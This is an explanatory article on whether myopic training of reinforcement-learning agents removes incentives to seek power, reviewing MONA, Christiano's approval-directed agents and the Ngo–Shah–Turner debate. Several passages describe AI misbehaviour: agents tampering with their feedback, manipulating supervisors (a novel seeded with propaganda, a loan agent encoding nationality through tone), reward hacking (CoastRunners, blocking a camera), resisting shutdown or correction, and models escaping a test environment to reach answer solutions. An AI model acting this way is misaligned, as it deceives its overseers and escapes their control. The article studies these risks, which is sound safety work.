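# Myopic and nonmyopic training of reinforcement learning agents and their effect on power-seeking

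## Short-sighted and far-sighted training, reward, approval and power

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, improves by trial and error. The agent takes actions, a supervisor gives feedback on them, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent so that well-scored behaviour becomes more frequent. The supervisor (some papers write "overseer") can be a person, another model or a few lines of code. In myopic training, only the feedback given for an action strengthens or weakens that action. In nonmyopic training, the ordinary kind, later feedback also strengthens the earlier actions that led to it.

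Some AI safety researchers argue that myopic training removes an agent's incentive to gain power (such as money, access or protection from being switched off) as a means to later reward. Others reply that a supervisor who scores actions by how much they help reach valuable states will reward gaining power anyway.

### States, actions and the sum of rewards

The standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state, which includes everything about the present situation that affects what can happen next. The agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number as feedback. Training changes the agent's policy, which is the rule that maps states to actions or to probabilities of actions. Many tasks are divided into episodes, such as a game of chess or a single programming problem, and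 the environment resets after each one. Other tasks have no natural end.

The designer decides how much happens in one step. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on a form of myopic training, ends a step wherever the agent receives a reward or a response from the environment that its next move could depend on. In one of the paper's tasks, a language model writes ten test cases for a programming problem in the first step and the code in the second, so each step is many words long. Because "one step ahead" can mean one keystroke or a whole document, a claim about one-step training means little unless it specifies how much a step includes.

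Over an episode the agent collects a string of rewards: r₀ for the present action, r₁ for the next, and so on. The return is their sum, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ (gamma), a number from 0 to 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Suppose an agent's job is to sort out a firm's shared files. It can tidy one folder by hand, which earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Or it can request the administrator password, log in with it, and then repair the whole file system, earning rewards of 0, 0 and 10 for the three steps.

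Tidying scores 1 whether the discount factor γ is 0 or 0.9. Requesting the password scores 0 when γ = 0 and 0.9² × 10 = 8.1 when γ = 0.9.

The two options tie when γ is about 0.32. The office is the same in both cases, and only the weight on what happens two steps later differs. If an agent receives a reward of 1 at every step forever, its return is 1/(1 − γ), which is 1 when γ is 0, 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99. An agent with a discount factor near 1 therefore gives weight to events a hundred steps away, while an agent with a factor of 0 counts only the reward from its present action.

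A common kind of training algorithm lets the agent act, works out the return that followed each action, and compares it with the agent's usual return from that state. If the return was better than usual, the algorithm makes the action more likely next time, and if it was worse, less likely. When γ = 0, the return is just r₀, so the 10 that came two steps after the request for the password never counts towards the return for that request. Farquhar and colleagues call the result a greedy policy and note that setting γ to 0 is equivalent to giving the agent a horizon of one step.

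*Open Problems in Myopia*, an essay by Hubinger and a coauthor, applies the term "time-limited myopic" to agents with "a time discount rate of zero", meaning that γ = 0 and the future counts for nothing. In economics, however, a discount rate of zero means that the future counts in full.

The return describes one run of events, and luck may have played a part in it. The Q-function averages the luck out. Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s and then following some given policy. Q*, the optimal version, assumes that every later action is the best available:

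Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (the expected value of the largest Q* in the next state)

The formula defines Q* in terms of itself, so one can calculate it backwards from the end. In the office example with γ = 0.9, the final repair is worth 10. Logging in leads to the repair, so it is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. Requesting the password leads to logging in, so it is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. The payoff thus gives value to the earlier actions that made it possible. With γ = 0, the second term vanishes and Q* is only the immediate reward.

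Credit assignment is the problem of working out which earlier actions deserve credit for a later result. It is hard when many actions come between cause and effect, or when most of them made no difference. In nonmyopic training, the algorithm assigns the credit. The supervisor need only recognise that the file system is in order at the end, and over many episodes the algorithm learns which steps tended to precede that outcome. Myopic training does not pass credit back from later results, so the score for each action must already include any credit for its later effects.

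### Reward and approval

Chess shows why the kind of feedback matters. The natural reward in chess is 1 for winning and 0 for every earlier move. An agent trained nonmyopically on this reward can become very strong, because credit for the win reaches back to the opening. An agent trained on the same reward with γ = 0 would learn only to deliver checkmate when it is one move away.

To train a chess agent myopically and still get a decent player, someone has to score its individual moves. This kind of score, called approval, reflects how good the supervisor judges an action to be, including the later effects the supervisor expects from it. Reward, by contrast, is feedback on what has happened at a step, and nonmyopic training adds it up over time. A supervisor can reward a win just by reading the final position, but to approve a move on the twelfth turn, they must judge where the game is heading.

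Farquhar and colleagues write the two kinds of feedback as parts of one sum. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (the "MONA" of the title), trains the agent to pick the action with the highest

r(s, a) = rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

where rᴵ is the instantaneous reward and rᴬ is the supervisor's estimate of how far the action has improved the prospects for the rest of the task. In mathematical terms both parts are rewards, and Farquhar and colleagues say as much. In practice they often do not try to separate them, and they treat the scores in their two language-model tasks as a single evaluation. The difference lies in where the number comes from. Filan (2025), introducing an interview about the method with its coauthor David Lindner on the podcast AXRP, put approval in everyday words as "a human's sense of whether those actions are generally good".

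In the office example, tidying a folder has an instantaneous reward of 1 and no future reward, because it ends the job. Requesting the password has an instantaneous reward of 0, so whether one-step training, with its discount factor of 0, favours the request depends on the supervisor's approval. A supervisor who expects the password to be useful and sees no harm in handing it over might give the request an approval of 7, in which case training favours it. If the supervisor thinks an office assistant should not have administrator rights, the approval might be −5, and training then favours tidying the folder.

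Approval need not come from a person who watches every move. Farquhar and colleagues list hand-written scoring rules, models fitted to human preferences, and other AI systems acting as approvers, and they add that for training offline the judgement could be as laborious as a prediction market or an entire research project. They do lay down one restriction, which is that approval should not depend on observing what the action actually led to. The supervisor forecasts and does not wait to see. (A looser arrangement, semi-myopic feedback, lets the supervisor watch the whole episode before scoring each action in it.)

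Approval and the optimal Q-function, Q*, both assign a number to an action in a state, and both take account of what happens afterwards. Q* is determined by the rewards and how the environment works, whether or not anyone can calculate it. But approval is someone's judgement, so it can be wrong or vague. It can also reflect concerns that the designer never wrote into the reward, such as who should hold the administrator password.

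### Three things called myopia

Writers on the subject use "myopia" for at least three different things, and many of their disagreements are about which one they mean.

Training is myopic, as defined above, when the discount factor is 0 and only an action's own feedback reinforces that action. This is a property of the training procedure, so one can check it by reading the code. If the office agent is trained this way, its action at the first step gets no credit for the repair at the third.

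Episodic myopia is a weaker limit, under which rewards count only until the end of the current episode. All three steps of the password plan fall within one episode, so with γ = 0.9 the request still scores 8.1. Only effects on later episodes are ignored. Hubinger's essay illustrates this with a toy problem in which an agent can press a button or leave it alone, and pressing gives a reward of 1 in the present episode and −10 in the next. Training that stops counting at the end of the episode reinforces pressing, because it includes only the 1. If the sum covered both episodes at full weight, pressing would score −9 and training would discourage it. *Scheming AIs*, a report by the philosopher Carlsmith, uses the term "beyond-episode goals" for aims that extend past the end of the episode.

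Most reinforcement learning on episodic tasks is myopic in this weaker sense, because the sum of rewards stops at the end of the episode. This limit excludes far more of the later rewards when an episode is one answer to one question than when it is a month of work.

An agent has myopic cognition if it does not choose its actions for their long-term effects. This is a property of the trained agent rather than of the training procedure. It is the property that would matter most once a system is in use, and also the hardest to define. Hubinger writes that myopic training might produce myopic cognition but is not sufficient for it, and concedes that nobody has yet worked out precisely what myopic cognition is.

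An agent that never received credit for later results may still learn to look ahead. Approval can depend on the later results the supervisor foresees, and an agent that also foresees them may predict the approval better. Farquhar and colleagues point out that myopically trained agents can have policies that work over long stretches even when nobody intended it. They compare these agents to language models, which learn by predicting one small piece of text at a time but still write coherent paragraphs. Conversely, an agent trained on later results does not necessarily plan. A simple program that learns noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) from wins and losses can come to set traps several moves deep without ever searching through sequences of future moves, because the values it has learned already reflect later results.

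### Power

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, which is broader than the usual sense of power over people. Money is the paper's example, because it is useful for many different ends. The paper contrasts money with physical restraint, since a person who cannot move will find most goals harder to pursue. The administrator password is power by this definition, because it helps with repairing the file system but would help just as much with deleting it, reading the payroll or locking everyone else out.

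Turner and colleagues define an action as power-seeking if it leads to states in which the agent has more power. The definition is comparative, so staying in operation with some options open seeks more power than shutting down with none. It also doesn't depend on motive. A program that requests a password because a manual said to and one that requests it as the first step of a takeover are both power-seeking in this sense. This is convenient for proving theorems, but it means that much of what counts as power-seeking is harmless or even part of the job, as when a delivery robot keeps its options open by recharging its battery.

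The informal case for expecting agents to gain power goes back to a 2008 paper by Steve Omohundro and to later work by Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell. An action is instrumental to a goal when it helps to achieve that goal. Some actions are instrumental to many goals, and Bostrom's "instrumental convergence thesis" holds that a broad range of intelligent agents is likely to take these actions whatever their final goals. Turner and colleagues give an example from Atari games, where avoiding the character's death helps both a player trying to finish the game and one trying only to see new screens. Gaining resources and staying in operation are also useful for many goals. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, gave the extreme example of an agent that is asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis (a famous open problem in mathematics). Although it has no interest in domination, it turns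 the planet and its inhabitants into computing equipment because more computers help it work on the proof.

Turner and colleagues cite Yann LeCun and Anthony Zador, among others, for the opposing view that such fears may come from reading human drives into machines. They replace the intuition about power with a number, roughly how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged across many possible reward functions. They use it to study when the best policy moves towards states with more power. They make no claim about when large AI systems might start to behave this way.

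## The argument that myopic training removes the incentive to gain power

The argument has four steps:

1. Power pays off later. A password or a budget is rarely worth much at the moment an agent gets it, and its value lies in what the agent can do with it afterwards.
2. Nonmyopic training passes later reward back to earlier actions, including the actions that gained the power.
3. Myopic training passes nothing back, so each action stands or falls by its own feedback.
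4. Under myopic training, therefore, nothing reinforces gaining power as a means to later reward.

Avoiding shutdown is the simplest example of power that helps an agent later. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), a paper about agents whose goals people can still change, quotes Stuart Russell's line "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". An agent is less likely to achieve its original goal if somebody shuts it down or replaces that goal. The paper treats the two cases as similar, since changing an agent's goal is much like shutting it down and starting a different agent. A goal-directed agent may therefore gain by interfering with people who want to correct it, or by hiding information that would prompt them to.

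A little arithmetic shows how much depends on the discount factor. Suppose that gaining some power costs the agent c in feedback now, because it takes time away from the task, and brings an extra b at every later step. Gaining the power then raises the return if

c < γb + γ²b + γ³b + … = γb/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 the right-hand side is 9b, and with γ = 0.99 it is 99b. With γ = 0 it is zero, so no later benefit, however large, can make up for even the smallest immediate loss of reward. If gaining the power loses no immediate reward, myopic training neither encourages nor discourages it. The argument rules out only reinforcement from later reward, so myopic training still reinforces an action that gains power if the action earns good feedback for some other reason.

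### Christiano's approval-directed agents and Hubinger's survey

The idea goes back to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who in 2014 proposed an alternative to machines that pursue goals. In his example, an AI called Arthur estimates how highly a human called Hugh would rate each available action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano called such a system an approval-directed agent. In *Abstract approval-direction*, a later article for the online reference work Arbital, he expresses the rule as choosing the action a with the largest V(a), a measure of how good the operator would judge a to be after thinking it over. He compares this with an agent that maximises a utility function U.

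Christiano preferred approval to goals mainly because he expected it to fail gracefully. If an apathetic overseer rates actions carelessly, the agent will behave carelessly too, and the overseer will soon notice. But an agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to conceal the mistake, because its users would otherwise correct it. Christiano also thought the overseer's job would be more feasible under approval, since nobody would have to evaluate the entire future of the universe before building the first system. People could start with simple agents and simple overseers, then improve both together.

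Christiano also sketched a version in which Arthur learns from examples of Hugh's ratings, some of which Hugh may fill in after the fact. A clever enough Arthur would work out that its rating is whatever Hugh eventually enters. AIXI, a mathematical idealisation of a reward-maximising agent, would then have a reason to influence what Hugh enters. Christiano argued that Arthur would not try to do this, because at each step it takes the action with the highest predicted rating for that step. He thought this design was much better than AIXI, but he would not have used it where the stakes were high.

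The proposal requires more than training an agent with a discount factor of 0, because it concerns how the agent makes decisions. Christiano recognized that Arthur might pursue goals internally to predict Hugh's ratings, and suggested that Arthur's internal decisions should be approval-directed as well.

By 2020, approval had become part of larger plans. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) compares these plans on safety and on competitiveness, meaning whether the training would be affordable and the resulting system useful. In one of them, approval-based amplification, the supervisor is a human together with a copy of the model that the human can consult, and training pushes the model towards answers this pair approves of. Hubinger points out that the approval is a myopic reward signal, so a one-step training algorithm can use it.

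He is most interested in deception. He hopes that inspectors could check whether a model's cognition is myopic, meaning that it chooses its outputs by some fixed standard rather than for their consequences, and that this would be easier than looking for deception directly. In his account, myopic training helps because it is at least compatible with myopic cognition, whereas optimising even partly for a nonmyopic reward could push the model away from it.

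Hubinger discusses power in connection with recursive reward modelling, in which people use earlier models to help judge later ones and train each model on a learned reward. If that reward is nonmyopic, he expects the models to be able to learn long-term strategies that short-term approval would not reinforce. He considers this useful but potentially dangerous. If the models care about anything beyond the current episode, they might value the final output differently and compete for control of the whole arrangement. He also sees a risk in training on approval, which directly rewards a model for fooling the human into approving.

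### Small errors in reward and in approval

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, gave a different version of the argument in a 2020 exchange with Richard Ngo, who saw little benefit in myopic training. Shah agreed that approval is harder to give than reward if people can specify the reward correctly, that perfect approval could be converted into perfect reward, and that myopic training need not produce myopic cognition. But he argued that approval is safer when feedback is imperfect, because small errors in a reward can make a catastrophe the best-scoring outcome, while small errors in approval are unlikely to. Most simple rewards give an agent reasons to gain resources and avoid shutdown, whereas approval does so only if the supervisor judges those actions correct.

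His example came from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players earn points by hitting targets along the course. OpenAI's researchers had assumed that the points would reflect progress in the race. But the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its laps so that the targets had just reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent still scored on average 20 per cent more than human players. DeepMind (2020) attributes the failure to flawed reward shaping, the practice of giving an agent some reward on the way to its objective. The points for targets changed the optimal policy from finishing the race to going in circles.

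Shah claimed that a human asked to approve each action would not have approved of circling. That seems right, but a human scoring whole races would probably have caught it too. OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of evaluative feedback might have kept the boat out of the lagoon, and it included ratings of entire episodes in that feedback. Shah basically accepted this and argued instead that people are better at giving approval than at giving reward. The boat is therefore good evidence against unattended, automatic scoring, but much weaker evidence about how many steps ahead an agent should be trained to consider.

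The office example from the previous section illustrates the more general point about errors. Suppose the program that checks the filing has a bug and awards 10 points for an empty drive, because an empty drive contains no misplaced files. A nonmyopic agent can request the administrator password, log in and delete everything, for rewards of 0, 0 and 10. With γ = 0.9, the bug adds 8.1 to the return for requesting the password, so one wrong reward at the last step reinforces a power-gaining action at the first. Suppose instead that a supervisor judges each action separately and makes a single mistake, approving the deletion. That mistake reinforces deletion by an agent that is already logged in as administrator, but it doesn't reinforce requesting the password or logging in.

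In the same exchange, Alex Turner, who led the paper *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, also argued that a dangerous policy is optimal under approval only if many partly independent judgements go wrong in the same direction. For example, if a plan takes five actions and the supervisor has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly approving each one, all five will be approved once in 100,000 attempts on average. Turner still expected some power-seeking, because a supervisor will not approve of actions that break the agent.

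Ngo replied that errors should be measured in the process that produces the approval, not by counting the affected states, because the count depends on how one divides up the states. His example was semi-myopic feedback, which the supervisor gives only after watching the whole episode. If a series of actions manipulates the supervisor into thinking the final state is wonderful, the supervisor then gives every action in the series a higher score. This single mistake reinforces the entire plan, just as a mistaken reward at the end would have. In the five-action example, the probability rises from 1 in 100,000 to as much as 1 in 10, because the five judgements share a cause.

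Shah answered that a supervisor who fears manipulation over some number of actions should not let the episode run that long before evaluating it. This addresses manipulation through what the supervisor has seen, but not any bias that the supervisor brings to all the judgements. Abram Demski, another participant, thought that independent noise in a supervisor's answers to different questions would do little harm, but that a wrong conclusion about human values could do a great deal if it fed into many later answers. Shah's argument is strong for the first kind of error but weak for the second.

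A poor rating scale can make a reckless action optimal even over a single step, without any plan or gain in power. Christiano described Arthur deciding whether to drive across a bridge that it thinks has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing, while believing that Hugh knows for certain whether the bridge will hold. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives. If Hugh instead rated a needless detour 0.995 and gave 0 only to driving onto a failing bridge, Arthur would take the detour.

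### Tampering with the feedback

An agent tampers when it corrupts the process that gives it feedback, for example by changing its recorded scores. The discount factor seems to matter most for this behavior. In the office example, suppose the administrator password also gives access to the file where the scores are kept. The agent requests the password, logs in and edits the file, earning 0 for each of these steps, and then earns 10 for every later step. With γ = 0.9, the return for requesting the password is 0.9³ × 10/(1 − 0.9) = 72.9, about nine times the return from honest repairs. With γ = 0, the return is only the score the supervisor gives the request, which is 0 here, because the inflated scores come later.

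*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) considers an assistant that deals repeatedly with the same users. If training maximises their total satisfaction, the assistant may nudge them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. In the extreme case, an agent gains enough power to control its feedback completely. Training on users' evaluations of individual actions does not physically prevent any of this, but an action's score does not depend on how it changes users' later preferences, so training does not select for causing such changes. The paper contrasts this with penalising tampering with feedback, which works only when people can detect the tampering, and it is hard to tell whether a system has shifted somebody's preferences. The paper's experiments were on school mathematics problems, and it lists the tampering argument among the motivations that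 have yet to be validated empirically.

Ngo conceded the point in theory. He wrote that a nonmyopic agent that can raise its feedback at some steps will learn to seek out those steps, whereas a myopic agent will learn that tampering is good in the states where it is possible but should not systematically steer towards those states. He thought a myopic agent could learn to tamper consistently only through rather specific mechanisms, such as altering how the approval function evaluates a closely related set of states.

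The concession leaves tampering within the current step untouched. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, a paper of which Ngo is a coauthor, work out what an ordinary agent learns when γ = 0 and its actions can inflate its scores. In state s it learns to take the action a with the largest value of

δ(s, a) + the expected value of c(s′)

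where δ is the supervisor's real approval, s′ is the state to which the action leads, and c(s′) is the amount by which scores are too high in that state. Say that honest work has an approval of 7 and pressing a button that inflates the score has an approval of −5. If the button adds 20, pressing it scores 15, and a fully myopic agent learns to press. The longer a step lasts, the more room there is for tampering of this kind.

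As a remedy, Uesato and colleagues propose separating the action that the agent takes from the action on which it gets feedback. The agent draws two actions independently from its policy, carries out one, and updates the policy using only the supervisor's feedback on the other. Pressing the button then inflates the score of whichever action was drawn for feedback, which on average favours no action over another. This holds when the inflation adds the same amount to every score in a given state, but would fail if the agent could raise the scores of particular actions.

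Ngo objected to the tampering argument because even basic precautions would make the training code hard to find and modify, so an agent would be very unlikely to learn to tamper with it through random exploration. In his view, an agent that did tamper would do so knowingly and intentionally, and would also have to stop people from shutting it down. He therefore thought the goal should be to prevent the intention, and he did not expect myopic training to help much with that. He called this line of thought very speculative. His confidence in basic precautions looks less secure since 2026, when OpenAI models in a cybersecurity evaluation escaped an isolated test environment and reached the database that held the solutions, although they did so by deliberate search rather than random exploration.

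The objection also covers only some kinds of tampering. An agent that only partly succeeds in changing its training code earns no extra reward, but an assistant can influence a person gradually. It can flatter a user slightly, earn a slightly better rating, and flatter more the next time. Ngo accepted that random exploration could find this kind of manipulation and that nonmyopic training would reinforce it, but argued that a myopic agent good enough to be useful would have the same problem.

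### What the argument assumes about approval

Myopic training stops the algorithm from passing credit back to actions that gained power, but the supervisor can still put the same credit into the approval. Christiano comes close to asking for this when he instructs Hugh to rate one action above another if Hugh expects it to have better consequences. Uesato and colleagues go further in their theoretical results, which assume a user who knows the environment well enough that maximising approval one step at a time also maximises the true long-run return. In the office example, such a supervisor would approve of the password request whenever the password helped. Ngo's main counterargument starts from approval computed in this way.

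The argument therefore depends on the supervisor sometimes marking down a useful action because of the power it brings. The agent must also be unable to influence its scores, so the supervisor has to give them before the results are in or separate them from the action taken. In the office example, a supervisor who objects to an assistant having administrator rights will mark down the password request, and one-step training keeps the 10 points at the end of the job from outweighing that mark.

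## The counterargument that a far-seeing supervisor rewards gaining power anyway

Ngo argued against myopic training in July 2020, in an essay and the discussion that followed it. He reasoned that for a myopically trained agent to do a long task well, the approval for each action must reflect how much that action helps to reach valuable states. Gaining power often helps to reach them, so a supervisor who judges accurately will score power-gaining actions highly, and training will reinforce those actions.

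In the office example, suppose the supervisor has perfect foresight and sets approval equal to Q* with γ = 0.9. Requesting the administrator password then scores 8.1 and tidying a folder scores 1. Because these scores already include discounted future rewards, an agent trained on them with a discount factor of 0 requests the password, just as a nonmyopic agent trained on the original rewards would.

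Since planning ahead also helps an agent to predict such approval, Ngo expected the same kinds of thinking to score well under both ways of training. (He also gave a formula that turns any approval function into a reward function with the same best actions.)

Ngo limited his claim in two ways. It concerns agents that act in the world, and he thought it applied less to systems that only propose high-level ideas, such as scientific theories. It also assumes that the myopic agent is competitive, meaning about as good at the task as a system trained in the ordinary way. His claim is therefore consistent with a less capable agent, such as an office assistant that never learns to do more than tidy folders, being perfectly safe.

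### The berry collector

Shah claimed that approval is safer than simple rewards. Ngo answered with the example of an agent that collects berries. A simple reward function gives the agent more points for more berries, so the agent has all the usual reasons to gain resources. With an equally simple approval function, the supervisor approves of an action insofar as they expect it to lead to more berries. If those expectations are right, the agent learns to gain the same resources.

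Ngo anticipated the objection that this approval function isn't simple, since it contains predictions about a complicated world. He replied that any approval function that could train a competent agent would have to contain such predictions. Most approval functions may well be safe, but that doesn't help if none of the safe ones specifies the behaviour people want.

Shah answered that a supervisor who saw the agent trying to take over the world for the sake of berries would disapprove, and the agent would stop. He anticipated the objection that a supervisor can do this with rewards too, and replied that he thought people were better at giving approval than reward. Ngo raised that objection in his exchange with Turner, arguing that a reward function can also penalise unauthorised power-gaining, as long as the supervisor is equally able to notice it in both cases. Turner called this the likely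 crux of their disagreement and hoped to come back to it.

In the office example, nonmyopic training favours tidying only if the penalty on the password request exceeds 7.1, the gap between the two returns. The same threshold applies to a supervisor who calculates approval by subtracting a penalty from Q*. But a supervisor who scores actions directly only has to rank the request below tidying, by any margin.

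The two methods also give different results when a later reward is not what the supervisor expected. If a bug makes the last reward 100 instead of 10, the request has a return of 81 before any penalty. A penalty of 8, which would have been enough without the bug, only lowers the return to 73. In myopic training, the request keeps whatever score the supervisor gave it. So for Ngo's parity to hold, the two supervisors must be equally able to notice power-gaining, and the one who uses rewards must also know roughly how much reward the power will bring.

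A supervisor who kept watching would see the penalty fail and could raise it. Ngo similarly wrote that supervisors could notice the same bad behaviour during nonmyopic training as during myopic training if they watched carefully. He allowed that myopic training might be useful as a commitment device that forces supervisors to pay attention, but he doubted that anyone would want to use it that way, given the effort of working out the likely results of every action.

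World takeover is also an easy case for Shah. A berry-collecting agent might first ask for a ladder, then for a second field, then for a bank account and the authority to hire pickers. Each is a form of power because it is useful for many goals, but each also brings in more berries, so a sensible supervisor would probably approve of most of them. Ngo's argument is very strong for power that the supervisor has good reason to grant, but much weaker for power that any supervisor would recognise as illegitimate, unless something impairs the supervisor's judgement.

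### The novel written one paragraph at a time

Ngo's other main example shows how that clouding might happen. An agent is learning to write bestselling novels. Its designers let it write only one paragraph at a time to remove any incentive to manipulate the supervisor, assuming that a single paragraph is too short to manipulate anybody. The agent plans a sequence of N paragraphs that make a good novel but together contain a lot of pro-AI propaganda.

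The supervisor scores the first paragraph by predicting the next N − 1 paragraphs to judge how good an opening it is. In doing so, they read the propaganda before the agent has written it. This manipulates them into giving the first paragraph a slightly higher score, and training reinforces the planning that produced that paragraph.

One might reply that the supervisor can foresee that the book will contain propaganda without working out its content. Ngo answered that the supervisor also has to know whether the propaganda helps make the book a bestseller, which requires analysing it well enough to understand its effects. He assumed that the supervisor can't tell in advance which passages would sway them, and so can't skip those passages. If they could tell, he argued, myopic training would offer no advantage. To readers who found this implausible, he pointed out that most of the training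 would happen in simulation, where the supervisor might run another copy to see how the book turns out. He admitted that this really stretches the definition of "myopia".

Farquhar and colleagues accept part of this counterargument. They note that an agent trained by their method still has an incentive to manipulate the source of its approval, for instance by convincing a human rater that an action will lead to desirable outcomes.

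Filan put the novel example to their coauthor Lindner, who agreed that such a policy could be optimal under myopic training but thought that training was much less likely to produce it. In his view, the example starts with an agent that already plans far ahead and wants to deceive people. Training works through local incentives, so the early steps of a manipulative plan would be reinforced only if they looked at least as good to the supervisor as the honest alternative, and such steps tend to look odd. Lindner objects to the last step of Ngo's argument, from "the supervisor would score this highly" to "training will reinforce it", because training can only reinforce what the agent tries.

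Filan answered with a story in which small steps are enough. An AI that makes chemicals stumbles on one that is mildly toxic to the nerves and makes people feel good. The supervisor imagines taking it, foresees feeling woozy and giving it a thumbs up, and treats that future thumbs up as a reason to give one now. Training then pushes the AI towards slightly stronger chemicals. Lindner did not dispute the story on its own terms, but he described the supervisor's mistake as outcome reward leaking into the approval. Filan readily admitted that the story is silly, and it depends on a supervisor who reasons badly.

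According to the discussion, approval fails when a supervisor foresees that an action will lead to high reward but misses the bad way in which the reward comes about. For example, a supervisor might approve a corporate structure that will clearly make profits, without seeing that the profits depend on something sketchy happening along the way. A supervisor who doesn't foresee the reward has no particular reason to approve the action, and one who foresees both the reward and the bad path to it will disapprove.

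Lindner thought a person who imagines a plan step by step was unlikely to have this kind of half-knowledge. He agreed that it could happen with a prediction market, where a few participants who understood the scheme might raise the forecast. Filan suggested that it could also happen with delegation. If the agent hands its work to another program or to a company, the supervisor may correctly predict that the target will be met without knowing how. Delegation is also one of the most common ways of gaining power, so this case is closer to Ngo's worry than the chemicals example is.

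### The competitiveness dilemma

Ngo used the novel to pose a dilemma about how detailed the supervisor's predictions are. If they are detailed enough to recreate the propaganda, the propaganda can influence the score. If they are too coarse to recreate it, the supervisor can't reward any plan that relies on equally detailed outputs, and the agent will not be competitive.

A supervisor could avoid this problem if manipulation depended more on exact details than ordinary work does, because an imprecise forecast could then leave out the manipulative outputs and still show how the work would turn out. Ngo considered this but thought that engineering generally depends more on exact details than persuasion does. He imagined a supervisor training an agent to build a rocket in simulation. The agent makes the simulated nuts and bolts months before they are needed, so the supervisor can't give positive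 feedback for making specific types unless they can predict that the rocket will need them. Ngo didn't rule out predictions that were good enough for building rockets but not for recreating manipulative outputs, though he thought they were pretty unlikely.

The rocket comparison supports a weaker conclusion than he wanted, because a forecast can be detailed in some respects and vague in others. To approve of a bolt, the supervisor needs to know about loads and thread sizes, but doesn't need to predict anything the agent will later write to them. Propaganda influences readers through its wording, so a forecast that leaves out the wording is harmless, however detailed its engineering. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that the agent could explain why an action is a good idea before the supervisor scores it, which would supply some of the missing engineering detail. They warn that this makes it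 easier for the agent to win approval by a trick within a single step, and the explanation is an obvious place for such a trick.

The dilemma is much harder to resolve when the product is meant to persuade. In a novel, an advertising campaign or a negotiation, the details that make the work succeed are often the ones that could sway the supervisor.

How far ahead a supervisor must look also depends on the task. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method would find it difficult or impossible to learn "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016 and which baffled top players, because the move's foresight surprised humans. Filan, who follows computer Go, was less sure. The commentators found the move unusual but seemed to make some sense of it once they saw it, and he thought that people can often understand other strange moves by reading ahead about ten moves,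 in a game of around 200. If so, a supervisor can approve of moves they would never have found, while forecasting much less than Ngo's argument seems to require. Filan proposed training a Go program on the judgement of a good amateur player to see how far it would surpass that level. Go is a favourable case, though, because a board position cannot manipulate the supervisor.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) describes a spectrum from approval based only on the overseer's own predictions to approval tied closely to achieved outcomes, at which point the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning again. Ngo in effect claims that no point on this spectrum is both safe and competitive.

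Farquhar and colleagues tested a form of approval that was close to rewarding outcomes. In their loan task, a language model first rewrites a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects it based on the rewritten text. They built the data so that nationality always matched the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70 per cent of the time. When another language model supplied the approval for the rewriting step, the myopically trained agent's decisions did not depend on nationality. The researchers then passed each rewritten application to a frozen model, which they were no longer training, and used the score of its decision as the approval instead. Training still optimized only one step ahead, but the agent learned to convey nationality through the tone of its rewritten applications, and the frozen model's decisions followed that tone.

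This is good evidence for the core of Ngo's argument. A discount factor of 0 gave little protection once approval tracked results. (The agent was passing on forbidden information and not gaining power, so the support is indirect.)

The same work gives less support to the other half of the dilemma. With the cruder approval, the loan agent did about as well as possible without using nationality. In a programming task, approval that ignored how thoroughly the agent's test cases covered the problem still led to better code than ordinary training did. But both tasks lasted only two steps, so neither required planning nearly as far ahead as ordering bolts months before a launch. The programming model was also already so good at such problems that the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer so that training could improve it.

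Heath used a small grid game in which the agent is supposed to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. Ordinary training teaches it to block the camera and score twice. He replaced ideal approval with approval learned from examples, which scored an action by how likely it was to be part of the intended behaviour minus how likely it was to be part of the cheating. In the best run the agent never cheated, but it showed the intended behaviour only 11.9 per cent of the time, compared with 99.9 per cent for ideal approval in the original researchers' data.

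That looks like Ngo's harmless but uncompetitive agent. However, the run had only 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and Heath attributes the failure to too little optimisation. The run is therefore almost no evidence of what the learned approval could have achieved with full training.

### Turner's reply: many separate judgements

Turner argued that a dangerous plan needs many partly independent judgements to go wrong together, and he illustrated this with two agents. The first maximises a reward for "Turner has a fun day". The second maximises his approval of each action, which he bases on whether he thinks the action will lead to a fun adventure. He expected the first agent to take over the world without giving him a very fun day. The second has no global score to maximise, and he judges its actions one at a time.

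Ngo denied that the judgements were even roughly independent, because Turner would be asking the same question about every action. If Turner has a mistaken idea of what leads to a fun adventure, the mistake will affect all his answers. Ngo is right that the answers can share a mistake, but they can still differ. A supervisor may misjudge what a bank account is for and still refuse the next request, and every extra step gives them another chance to refuse.

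Turner then asked why chains of manipulative actions should involve power. Manipulation and power-seeking are different, and he wondered whether anyone would have thought of power here without already having reward maximisers in mind. Another participant expected a realistic agent to look more like one that manipulates Turner and his immediate surroundings. Ngo replied that the supervisor will predict that power helps in reaching valuable states, and will therefore approve of it.

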